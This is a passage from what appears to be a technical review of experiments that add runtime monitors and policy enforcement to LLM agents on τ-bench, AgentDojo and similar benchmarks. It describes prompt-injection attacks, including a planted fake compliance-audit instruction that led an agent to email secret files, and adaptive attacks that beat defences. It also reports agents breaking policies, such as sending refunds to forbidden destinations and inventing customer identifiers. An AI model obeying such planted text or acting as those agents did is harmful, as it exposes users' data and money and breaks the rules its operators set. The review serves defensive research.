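The method of detection can also miss violations. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs a compromised script while editing a document. The script creates an unauthorized folder, which a later step deletes. The log records only that the script ran, and the folder is gone from the machine's final state, so a test based on those two sources would count the run as safe. Model judges can be badly wrong too. In one experiment that Kutomanov cites, a judge found that 65.7% of responses obeyed all ten instructions, while a check by code found 21.3%.

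Few of these tests involve a realistic customer. McCauley and colleagues' scenarios each have only one user message. When a language model plays the customer, as in τ²-bench, some of its mistakes make the task impossible and unfairly lower the agent's score. Other mistakes could make the task easier, for example if the simulated customer drops an argument that a real one would continue. A scripted customer also doesn't learn between sessions, whereas a thief can try many stories and reuse one that works.

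## Experiments that add enforcement to the same agent

To measure how much a monitor helps, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without enforcement, keeping the written policy in the prompt both times. Tests that only state rules in the prompt measure how often agents break them, but not how much a monitor would help.

Most of these experiments use τ-bench or τ²-bench, which require a final database state that complies with the policy. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the agent succeeds by refusing, so a monitor that blocks the refund can raise the success rate.

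### What 100% compliance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, their solver-based monitor, on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. They also wrote 34 adversarial tasks, half for each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Their headline result is that compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The two starting figures match an average over all 199 tasks, which hides large differences between honest and dishonest customers:

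| Compliance without Agent-C | Ordinary retail | Ordinary airline | Adversarial retail | Adversarial airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 78.4% |

In one retail case, a customer returns an order and insists on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original card. R2 forbids this because it allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card already on the account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rule in its prompt and still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

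With Agent-C, all the compliance scores in the table become 100%, with no variation over three trials. Kamath and colleagues write that they measured compliance by analyzing each finished trace, and their description of the metrics mentions no specification other than the one Agent-C enforced. If they scored the traces against that specification, their theorem already guarantees 100% for every session that ends normally. The scores would then confirm that the software works as designed, but they wouldn't show whether the rules were translated correctly. For example, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as compliant under their loose formula for R2.

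The same applies to the reported harm rate of 0%. The paper counts a run as harmful only if the agent achieves the forbidden goal *and* breaks the policy, so an agent that always complies is never counted as causing harm.

The scoring may also make the unrestricted agents look worse than they were. Agent-C records a customer's approval through an added tool, `action_confirmed`. If the scorer looks for that call, an agent that asked for and received approval in the chat but didn't call the tool would count as breaking the rule.

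### Safe success with four guards

Kamath and colleagues measure task success as safe success. On ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised safe success from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 71.0% to 73.6% for GPT-5. On airline tasks, safe success rose from 42.0% to 43.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 38.0% to 42.8% for GPT-5.

Part of this gain could come from runs that would have reached the right final state without enforcement but broke a rule on the way. Making those runs compliant is an improvement, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks completed.

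The team compared Agent-C with two other guards, but only on open Qwen3 models. One was AgentSpec, which checks calls against hand-written rules. The other was DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model judge that reads the policy in English. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the results on ordinary tasks were:

| Guard | Retail compliance | Retail safe success | Airline compliance | Airline safe success |
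|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec scored slightly higher than Agent-C on airline safe success, even though Kamath and colleagues report that it failed to enforce limits on flight cancellations and didn't always ensure that the agent identified the user first. They wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's checks can read the whole trace, so a more complete set of rules could probably have caught these violations. AgentSpec's 84.1% therefore depends at least as much on the rules they wrote as on AgentSpec itself.

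DynaGuard doubled compliance but made the agent less useful, cutting safe success on retail tasks by more than half. With the two smaller Qwen3 models, it also lowered safe success on retail tasks but raised it somewhat on airline tasks.

### Gains measured by the benchmark's own score

Two other studies are better evidence on task success because they use the benchmark's own score, which doesn't depend on the enforced rules.

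*Reason Less, Verify More* (July 2026) added four deterministic gates, each a short Python check, to an agent working on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4.0 to 21.2 points. The team repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task and found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent. Its pass^5, the chance of solving a task in all of five attempts, rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

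Success can rise this much because the airline tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. In 78% of the failed runs without gates, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error, so the agent had no reason to suspect a mistake. A gate refuses the mistaken request, and the agent can respond to that refusal.

The repeat runs account for randomness in sampling, but not for the choice of tasks. The team wrote the gates from the airline policy and evaluated them on the same 50 tasks, so the gates might do less well on new ones.

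*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports a larger test with stronger models. Its monitor, FORGE, enforced several dozen Datalog rules in each of the airline and retail domains, and each model attempted every task four times with FORGE and four times without. The table gives success rates in percent, without and then with FORGE:

| Model | Airline pass^1 | Airline pass^4 | Retail pass^1 | Retail pass^4 |
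|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 72.0 | 88.4 → 89.0 | 77.2 → 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 → 77.5 | 34.0 → 62.0 | 82.9 → 86.0 | 64.0 → 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5 → 81.0 | 76.0 → 68.0 | 87.5 → 87.3 | 74.6 → 77.2 |

The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. The four gates raised GPT-5.2's airline success from 61.2% to 71.6%, and FORGE raised it from 63.0% to 77.5%. The gates' result with GPT-5.2 is much less certain than their result with GPT-4o mini, because nobody has repeated it and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points.

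These scores measure success, and a successful run can still include violations. An audit of FORGE's 1,368 retail runs without enforcement found 17 in which the agent used product tools before identifying the customer, and 13 of these received full marks. Neither arm enforced or scored the policy's rule against making several tool calls at once, and in each arm about a third of the airline turns with tool calls broke it.

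### Gemini's fall and the "any denial" subgroup

Gemini's airline score fell when FORGE was on, but probably not because FORGE was blocking permitted actions. FORGE blocked a call from Gemini on only two of the 50 airline tasks, and Gemini's success rate on those two rose from 12.5% to 37.5%. The fall came from the other 48 tasks, where FORGE blocked nothing.

Chance is the more likely explanation, because the drop of 1.5 points amounts to three runs out of 200, and the drop of eight points in pass^4 to four tasks out of 50. Some of the gains may also be due to chance. GPT-5.2 passed 14 more airline tasks in all four attempts with FORGE than without it, but FORGE had blocked nothing on four of those 14.

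According to the paper, the most informative comparison is limited to the "any denial" cases, the combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call during the four enforced runs. In these cases, the success rate rose by 31.1 points on airline tasks, from 38.6% to 69.7%, and by 8.3 points on retail tasks. It hardly changed in the other cases.

The comparison uses the same tasks with and without enforcement, so task difficulty is the same on both sides. But it is still biased, because tasks are selected for the subgroup based on what happened in the enforced runs. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden cancellation in about one run out of eight on some task, which is run four times with enforcement and four times without. The task joins the subgroup only if the mistake happens in an enforced run. The enforced runs in the subgroup therefore contain a disproportionate number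 of attempted violations.

This selection probably biases the result against FORGE, since an agent that has just made a mistake is less likely to finish the task even if the monitor catches it. So the 31.1 points aren't obviously inflated, but the size of the error is unknown. The selection also undermines the paper's use of the "no denial" cases to measure pure chance, because their enforced runs contain no blocked violations by definition, while their unenforced runs may contain real ones.

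A fairer experiment would run the monitor in both arms but let it block calls in only one. Researchers could then use the same criterion in both arms to select the runs in which an agent attempted a violation. Until someone does this, the averages over all tasks are the safer figures. The total effect is the same either way, because a 31.1-point gain on 33 of 150 airline cases equals 6.8 points across all 150, which is FORGE's entire average airline gain.

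*Reason Less, Verify More* similarly splits its tasks by whether a gate fired. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where one did, and by five percentage points on the other 24, a rise that could be due to chance. This split is also based on the gated runs.

### One useful gate and one harmful one

*Reason Less, Verify More* also checked whether each gate had blocked the right calls. The team compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the block as a mistake if the solution contains that call. The audit covers the four gates and a fifth candidate that the team left out of the main test:

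| Gate | Calls blocked | Wrongly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic-economy limits (not in main test) | 18 | 3 | 83% |
| Passenger count can't change | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 19 times out of 20. Like the other gates, it is deterministic, so it repeats the same mistake.

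According to the paper, the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the improvement. It was the only one of the five gates whose removal from the full set lowered the success rate, while removing any of the others raised it by three to six points. However, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by only two points, which is surprisingly little if it produced most of a 12-point gain. Differences of a few points could easily be noise, so the removal test only weakly supports the claim.

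The clearest evidence for the cancellation gate is a single task in which the customer lies about the circumstances to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates solved it in all 16 runs, while no configuration without them solved it more than once in 16. The gate looks up the booking in the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect its decision. A better-worded prompt would be unlikely to help, because the agent knows the rule but has the wrong facts.

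### What agents do after a refusal

After an enforcer blocks a forbidden action, the agent still has to find another way to finish the task. Agents using FORGE usually did, succeeding in 52 of the 68 airline runs in which it blocked a call and in 108 of the 131 such runs in retail. The blocked retail calls included 24 with a wrong refund destination and 18 made before the agent had identified the customer.

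FORGE gave reasons for its refusals, and in a drug-safety workflow it told agents exactly what to do to comply. Five cooperating GPT-4.1 agents had to judge whether a class of drugs raises or lowers the risk of some outcome. The policy required them to register with a supervisor before fetching drug labels from a US government database. In 15 runs without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests, and no run complied. With FORGE, they again attempted 40 unauthorized requests, but the monitor blocked each one and told the agent to register, and all 15 runs then complied.

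The agents gave the right answer in all 30 runs, so the test could show only that enforcement did not reduce accuracy. Enforcement raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. The approval was close to a formality, since the refusal message told agents to keep calling the registration tool until it approved them. The test is good evidence that agents will take a required extra step when someone explains it, but it provides little evidence about whether a supervisor could have stopped them.

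A monitor that only blocks calls can leave an agent stuck. In one of the airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the gates blocked call after call and the agent never found a permitted alternative, so it failed all five runs. Anand and colleagues saw agents repeat blocked calls "over and over" under the three guards they compared with MENTOR, their own monitor, which also suggests a next step.

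Often the blocked call is sensible but comes too early, as when an agent tries to book a flight before checking the distance. Booking still looks like the way to complete the task, so the model may well propose it again unless the refusal message names the missing step. Skipped steps were also the main failure on the group's own MANTRA benchmark, and a monitor can't correct an omission just by blocking calls.

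On four sets of tasks from MANTRA, two of them adapted from τ²-bench, MENTOR changed pass^5 for two commercial models as follows:

| Task set | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| τ²-bench retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| τ²-bench airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Each figure has a standard error of five to eight points, so Haiku's improvement on any one set could be chance, but all eight changes go in the same direction. The benchmark scored these runs with its own checks rather than the specification that MENTOR enforced, which may be one reason the results fall well short of 100%.

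Weak models gained the most on simpler procedures. On AgentOrca's banking tasks, Llama 3.1's score rose from 0% to 76%. On MANTRA, text advice sometimes helped Llama little, as the model had trouble acting on it. MENTOR's token version, which masks forbidden tools, raised Llama's scores from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%.

It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the advice. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, because Anand and colleagues generated its rules with the same procedure they used for MENTOR's. MENTOR did better, but it also used a language model to interpret text, while AgentSpec relied on fixed keywords. ActPlane's kernel-level test better isolates the effect of giving reasons, since it ran the same engine with and without them. After a detected violation, agents complied about three times as often when they received a reason.

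### A verifier that didn't help

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 τ-bench sessions with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one version, the agent called tools directly. The other two versions added a planning step and a verifier, which reviewed each proposed action and could reject it with a critique. Only one of the two verifiers had the policy's rules in its instructions. The verifiers intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings and the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

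It would be easy to conclude from this that enforcement makes agents safe at the cost of making them useless. But safe success was already close to zero without a verifier:

| Safe success | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

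Adding a verifier did not lower the rate of success without rule violations in any setting. Overall success, which includes runs that broke rules, hardly changed, except that it fell about three points for GLM on airline tasks. The verifier was expensive and did little good.

The verifier was also not enforcement in the strict sense. It was the same small model as the agent with a different prompt, so it probably shared many of the agent's misunderstandings. After three rejections in a row, the software carried out the agent's last proposal anyway, so the verifier couldn't guarantee anything. This override happened in only 28 sessions, and when Sah and colleagues counted those sessions as failures, only one success disappeared. The override therefore doesn't explain the low scores.

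Invented identifiers explain more. In one retail session, a customer refused to share personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The tool found a match, and the agent completed the task. A separate audit script found an invented or otherwise ungrounded identifier in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail sessions. That rate is hard to reconcile with a verifier that catches 94% of violations, unless the verifier and the script used different definitions of a violation. The paper also describes the 94% inconsistently, as a share of forbidden actions in one place and a share of sessions in another.

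The script may also have been too strict. Its definition covers identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Taken literally, this would include an order number that the customer typed into the chat, even though that is a legitimate source.

Small model size is only part of the explanation. Agent-C raised the safe success of Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, from 11.3% to 42.1% on retail tasks. The two experiments used different simulated customers and different definitions of a violation, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a small model can work with a monitor if the monitor is accurate. Sah and colleagues themselves recommend a deterministic check that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't retrieved earlier in the session.

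The study is a good argument against letting a small model act as its own judge. It provides little evidence about large models or about deterministic enforcement, which it didn't test. A general claim that runtime enforcement lowers task success would need other evidence.

Enforcement overhead also varies greatly between designs. FORGE's rule checks typically took less than a millisecond and raised the average cost of a τ²-bench run by less than 4%. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 333 seconds without a guard, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, most of the extra tokens went to planning and verification by a language model.

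### When enforcement raises success and when it lowers it

A rough formula ties these results together. Let *v* be the share of runs in which the agent proposes a forbidden action that would ruin the task, and *r* the chance that it recovers after a block. Let *b* be the share of runs in which the monitor blocks a permitted action, and *ℓ* the average loss in the chance of success when it does. Then

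$$\text{change in success} \approx v\,r - b\,\ell$$

FORGE's airline results fit this well. In 52 of the 600 enforced runs, the agent succeeded after being blocked. If every block was correct and all 52 runs would otherwise have failed, FORGE would have added 52 successes, but the measured gain was 41.

On retail tasks, agents succeeded after a block in 108 of 1,368 runs, but the measured gain was only about 16 runs. The retail tools already reject many forbidden requests with an error message, so a monitor often duplicates the tool's own check. In the formula, *v* is small because few of these actions would have ruined the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested gates on eight retail tasks for this reason. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance, and the team traced most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected requests.

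Success falls when *b* or *ℓ* is large, as with the baggage gate, or when *r* is close to zero because the agent keeps repeating the same call. Both conditions probably contribute to DynaGuard's effect on retail tasks, but Kamath and colleagues don't analyze its errors in enough detail to confirm this.

The formula also implies that the gain in success should shrink as models improve. When a model rarely proposes a forbidden action, the monitor has little to correct but still makes its own mistakes. Gemini was already close to this point on airline tasks, where FORGE intervened only twice. With GPT-5.2, the four gates raised the average but caused losses on three tasks. With newer models, the same rules might produce no average gain, or even a small loss.

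A shop might want to enforce R2 even then. Success rates count every failed task equally, but a refund sent to a thief costs much more than one an employee has to finish by hand.

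## Experiments under prompt injection

In most of the experiments above, the agent broke rules through its own mistakes or because a customer misled it. A prompt injection comes from material the agent reads while it works. The tests below mostly use AgentDojo, which scores both whether the attack succeeds and whether the agent completes the user's task.

### An instruction and a policy against the same attack

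*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, which describes the Datalog monitor FORGE, includes a small test of a rule much like R3 (do not send customer data to any outside address). An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini had to summarize a document and email the summary. The document contained a planted instruction, presented as a mandatory compliance audit, to send top-secret files to an outside address. With only a prompt instruction not to leak data, the agent sent out secret merger plans in all five trials.

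FORGE then enforced two policies in three configurations. One policy compares the clearance levels of the files, the agent and the recipient, and FORGE enforced it with the agent at two levels. The other blocks an email to an outside recipient once both untrusted text and sensitive data have influenced it. No data leaked in five trials of each configuration, and the agent completed a harmless version of the task every time.

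The test used a single older model and a tiny sample. A defence that failed a third of the time would still have a 13% chance of passing all five trials. The better reason to trust the three results of zero failures is that the email had to pass a check that the document's wording couldn't influence. The prompt instruction's five failures show that such an instruction can fail completely, but not how often it would fail with a current model.

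### FORGE on AgentDojo

The same paper reports a much larger comparison on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. Each configuration ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, five times over. All four configurations below include a simple prompt defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Added to the prompt defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
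|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Information-flow labels | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The tool filter uses a language model to identify which tools the task needs and removes the others before the agent starts. The provenance policy checks where a tool call's arguments came from. The label policy comes from FIDES, Microsoft's information-flow design.

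With no defence, attacks succeeded more often (25.2%) and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks (79.0%) than with the prompt defence. The two enforced policies stopped about the same share of attacks, so the provenance policy was clearly the better of the two here. Choosing between it and the tool filter is harder, because the policy cut attack success by a further 2.2 points but also lowered ordinary task completion by 11 points. That trade-off might suit a bank better than a travel agency.

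### Why the labels cost so much

As in the earlier blender example, the label policy blocks every consequential call once the agent has read one untrusted document, even if the user's request supplied all the arguments. The agent can rarely recover, because rewording the call doesn't remove the label. Agents completed 10 of the 287 ordinary runs in which the label policy blocked a call, compared with 36 of 151 for the provenance policy.

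The 33.2% probably understates what FIDES can do. FORGE applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's standard agent, but the full FIDES design also keeps untrusted text out of the context by storing it in variables. Costa and colleagues tested both arrangements with GPT-4o across AgentDojo's four environments. On average, the standard agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks without policy checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the checks. With the reasoning model o1, which handled the variables better, FIDES's lead over the standard agent under the same checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

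Part of the loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues count 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks as ones where the right action depends on the data.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the standard agent without checks, 21 on FIDES without checks, and none on either with checks. The zero count excludes actions that the policy allowed and attacks that only changed the agent's text. It also depends on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company deploying an agent has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

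### The attacks that remained

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that, with the prompt defence on, AgentDojo scored 43 of 4,745 attacked runs as successes under the provenance policy. In 33 of them, the agent tried to make the attacker's calls in Slack and FORGE refused every one. AgentDojo counted these runs because it scores that attack by what the agent attempts. The other ten came from an attack meant to make the agent recommend a certain hotel in its final reply. The label policy's 30 recorded successes were of the same two kinds. Without the blocked attempts, the attack success rate falls to 0.2% for the provenance policy and 0.3% for the label policy, and all the remaining successes are in the agent's text.

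Stricter rules on tool calls wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because FORGE didn't check the final reply. Code can check a reply for specific secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter of this kind allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But such a filter can't recognize a bad hotel recommendation.

Without the prompt defence, three attacks got a forbidden action past the provenance policy by making the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for the highest-rated hotel within a price limit for the same dates. FORGE enforced the policy correctly, but the policy had no rule for comparing prices or ratings, so it allowed the booking.

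### Progent and the source of the policy

Progent checks calls against a policy that a language model writes for each task. Shi and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Their unprotected agent did considerably worse than the one in FORGE's test, so the two systems' final rates are not directly comparable. Progent's figures come from the setting that approves every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each request, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

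Other teams' results also depend on who writes the policy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observed no successful attacks against Progent with hand-written policies. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reran Progent with automatically generated policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%.

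Twelve of the 16 remaining successes involved just two tasks, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy derived from such a request can't specify the correct account, so it allowed payments to the attacker's. Yu and colleagues' own gate uses rules compiled from a written policy, which allows payments only to people the user has named or the account has paid before. The gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, and the agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks, although with only 16 tasks the gate's lead over Progent on that measure could be due to chance. In one of the two bill tasks, the gate also blocked the genuine payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

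Constrained generation also depends on a good policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) applied constraints to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it one token at a time. No AgentDojo attack succeeded, but the experiment supplied an ideal policy for every task.

### CaMeL and the 2026 open models

CaMeL has a model write a program of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data. According to Yu and colleagues, for some models no attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In the main configuration, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Across six model configurations, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 3 to 32 percentage points.

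One reason for the loss is that the model has to write the code that processes each tool's output before it has seen any output. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL reached reasonable success rates only after descriptions of every tool's output format were added. These descriptions have to be written only once for a given set of tools.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran the broadest recent comparison, with 15 open-weight models, several of them from 2026. Thirteen have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Each model acted as the agent and also wrote whatever policy or program the defence enforces:

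| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 |

Of the 15 models, 14 wrote a Progent policy that let an attack through. A bad CaMeL program usually fails to run instead, which leaves the user's task undone. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of its runs.

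Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models followed planted instructions more often and their policies did not offset this.

In CapLite, the model commits to a list of changes before it reads any tool results. Ordinary code then enforces the policy by allowing a change only if the user's request states every recipient, amount and object it affects. The text of messages is unrestricted. CapLite stopped every attack in the table, but the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without protection. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor planning by small models. In 43% of the failures on ordinary tasks, the plan left out a change that the task required. The results are therefore a poor guide to how CaMeL or CapLite would perform with a frontier model.

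The least favourable result for enforcement comes from agents that work through a command line. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to such agents and tested both controls on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither clearly reduced attack success, and Progent cut task success by 64–75% on three of the four models with usable data. These results apply only to the adapted versions, but they fit the earlier point that checking a shell call reveals little about what the command will do.

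### Replaying recorded attacks through a temporal monitor

Kekatos and colleagues tested temporal rules by replaying AgentDojo's published records of GPT-4o runs through the monitor MonPoly, instead of running an agent. Each of their five general rules requires approval before one type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

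These figures are weak evidence about temporal logic, because the records lack the history that the rules refer to. An AgentDojo user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve anything later. The rule "No transfer without approval" therefore flags every transfer, as a keyword search would. In banking, where legitimate tasks also move money, the rules flagged nearly all the successful attacks and about four in five harmless runs. The records also lack timestamps, so rules with time limits could not be used.

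The team's rule on unfamiliar payees, described earlier, did better. Compared with the general rule on moving money, it reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell from 79% to 70%. (There were only 25 harmless runs in this comparison.)

The team's forgery test showed that provenance records must also be protected. A test that doesn't include attacks on the records won't reveal whether a rule is protected.

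The replay can't show what an agent would have done after a block, so the 29.3% measures interventions, not failed tasks. The rules often fired early enough that they could have prevented the attack, though. In 52% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, and in another 18% it fired at that call.

Approvals are missing from attack benchmarks, but not from agent records in general. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, where a simulated customer talks with the agent throughout, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything. Records from a refund agent would look more like these, and would contain approvals for the same five rules to check.

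### What a fixed attack set can show

When Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo in 2024, its attacks succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of a selection of these attacks succeeded against a recent model, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove planted instructions, and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of tasks with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. The 2026 percentages would all fit a set of only 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor.

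Changing the attack can also change the result for the same model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. A detection filter reduced this to zero, but newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) used AgentDojo's tasks with a different kind of attack and reported a 50.7% success rate against GPT-5.5 with no defence.

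As with an agent's own mistakes, a monitor can add less protection when the model already resists the attacks in a test. In a banking test in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), the agents made only seven calls on an attacker's behalf. A gateway blocked all seven, but it also blocked one genuine payment to a new payee.

Prompt defences need testing against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two prompt defences that had held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as little as 1%. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted only 66% of attacks at the largest budget.

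There is less evidence of this kind about enforcement. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time and the standard attack 4.2%. It cautions that the 2.6% figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing defences on identical cases and measuring how much each one impairs ordinary tasks. A single successful attack also proves that a defence has a hole. A run of failed attacks is more informative about a deterministic check than about a prompt, because rewording an attack doesn't affect a check that never reads its text. But the set covers only some goals and routes. Yu and colleagues' gate let no money reach the attacker's account, yet in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent an injected payment to someone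 the account had paid before, which the policy allows. A shop testing R2, its rule on refund destinations, would probably learn more from looking for ways to reach the payment service without going through the monitor than from trying another thousand attack texts.

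## How much of real rule sets can be formalized

The experiments so far tested rules that researchers had already turned into code, so they don't show how much of an organization's existing rulebook a program could check. To find out, researchers have taken written rules, sorted them by what is needed to check them, and tested whether the formal versions mean the same as the originals.

### Rules for coding agents

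Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The team behind *ActPlane*, the kernel-level monitor, collected 84 such files from 64 popular projects and split them into 2,116 statements. About a third only describe the project. The other 1,361 are rules, which the team sorted by what a program would have to examine:

| What a check has to examine | Share of rules | Example |
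|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single system event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events and their history | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

A language model did the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

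The last three groups make up the 83% of rules that the team calls system-observable, but ActPlane's kernel checks cover only the last two, which contain 607 rules, or about 45%. The kernel can detect that an agent wrote to a file, but a rule about the file's contents needs another program to read the file and judge it. A linter (a program that checks code for style and common mistakes) can do this for the rule about `const` and `let`, but there is no such test for a rule that code must be easy to read.

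Most of those rules are also incomplete. "Run the full test suite" doesn't name the command that runs it. Of the 1,127 observable rules, only 26.4% name everything a check needs. Another 64.2% depend on facts about the project, and 9.4% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved a change. Most of the complete rules concern file contents, which the kernel can't check. The paper's percentages imply the last row of this table:

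| Rules | Number | Share of all rules |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 1,361 | 100% |
| System-observable | 1,127 | 83% |
| Within reach of the kernel checks | 607 | 45% |
| Within reach, and naming everything the check needs | about 80 | about 6% |

The rules that need history are the least complete, with 95% of them depending on the project or the task.

An agent can often find the missing facts by reading the project. GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules into ActPlane's language, at an average cost of about three cents per rule. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. But in the replay test described earlier, some of the compiled rules were too narrow and others too broad. GPT-5.5 then revised its rules once, after being shown the violations they had missed. Detection rose from 77.2% to 94.7%, although the second figure was measured on the same recorded runs used for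 the revision.

Nor would every translated rule stop an agent. About two thirds of the clauses only send the agent a notice.

### Rules for customer service and medicine

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviews 80 benchmarks for agent safety. In 49, the agent receives no safety rules and has to guess what the designers expect. Another 19 state only a goal, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe", and five are unclear. The remaining seven contain rules that a program could plausibly verify. In five of those seven, the rules apply across tasks, and all five test agents with a narrow job, such as booking flights. These counts cover only rules written by researchers, and a company with lawyers may well write better ones.

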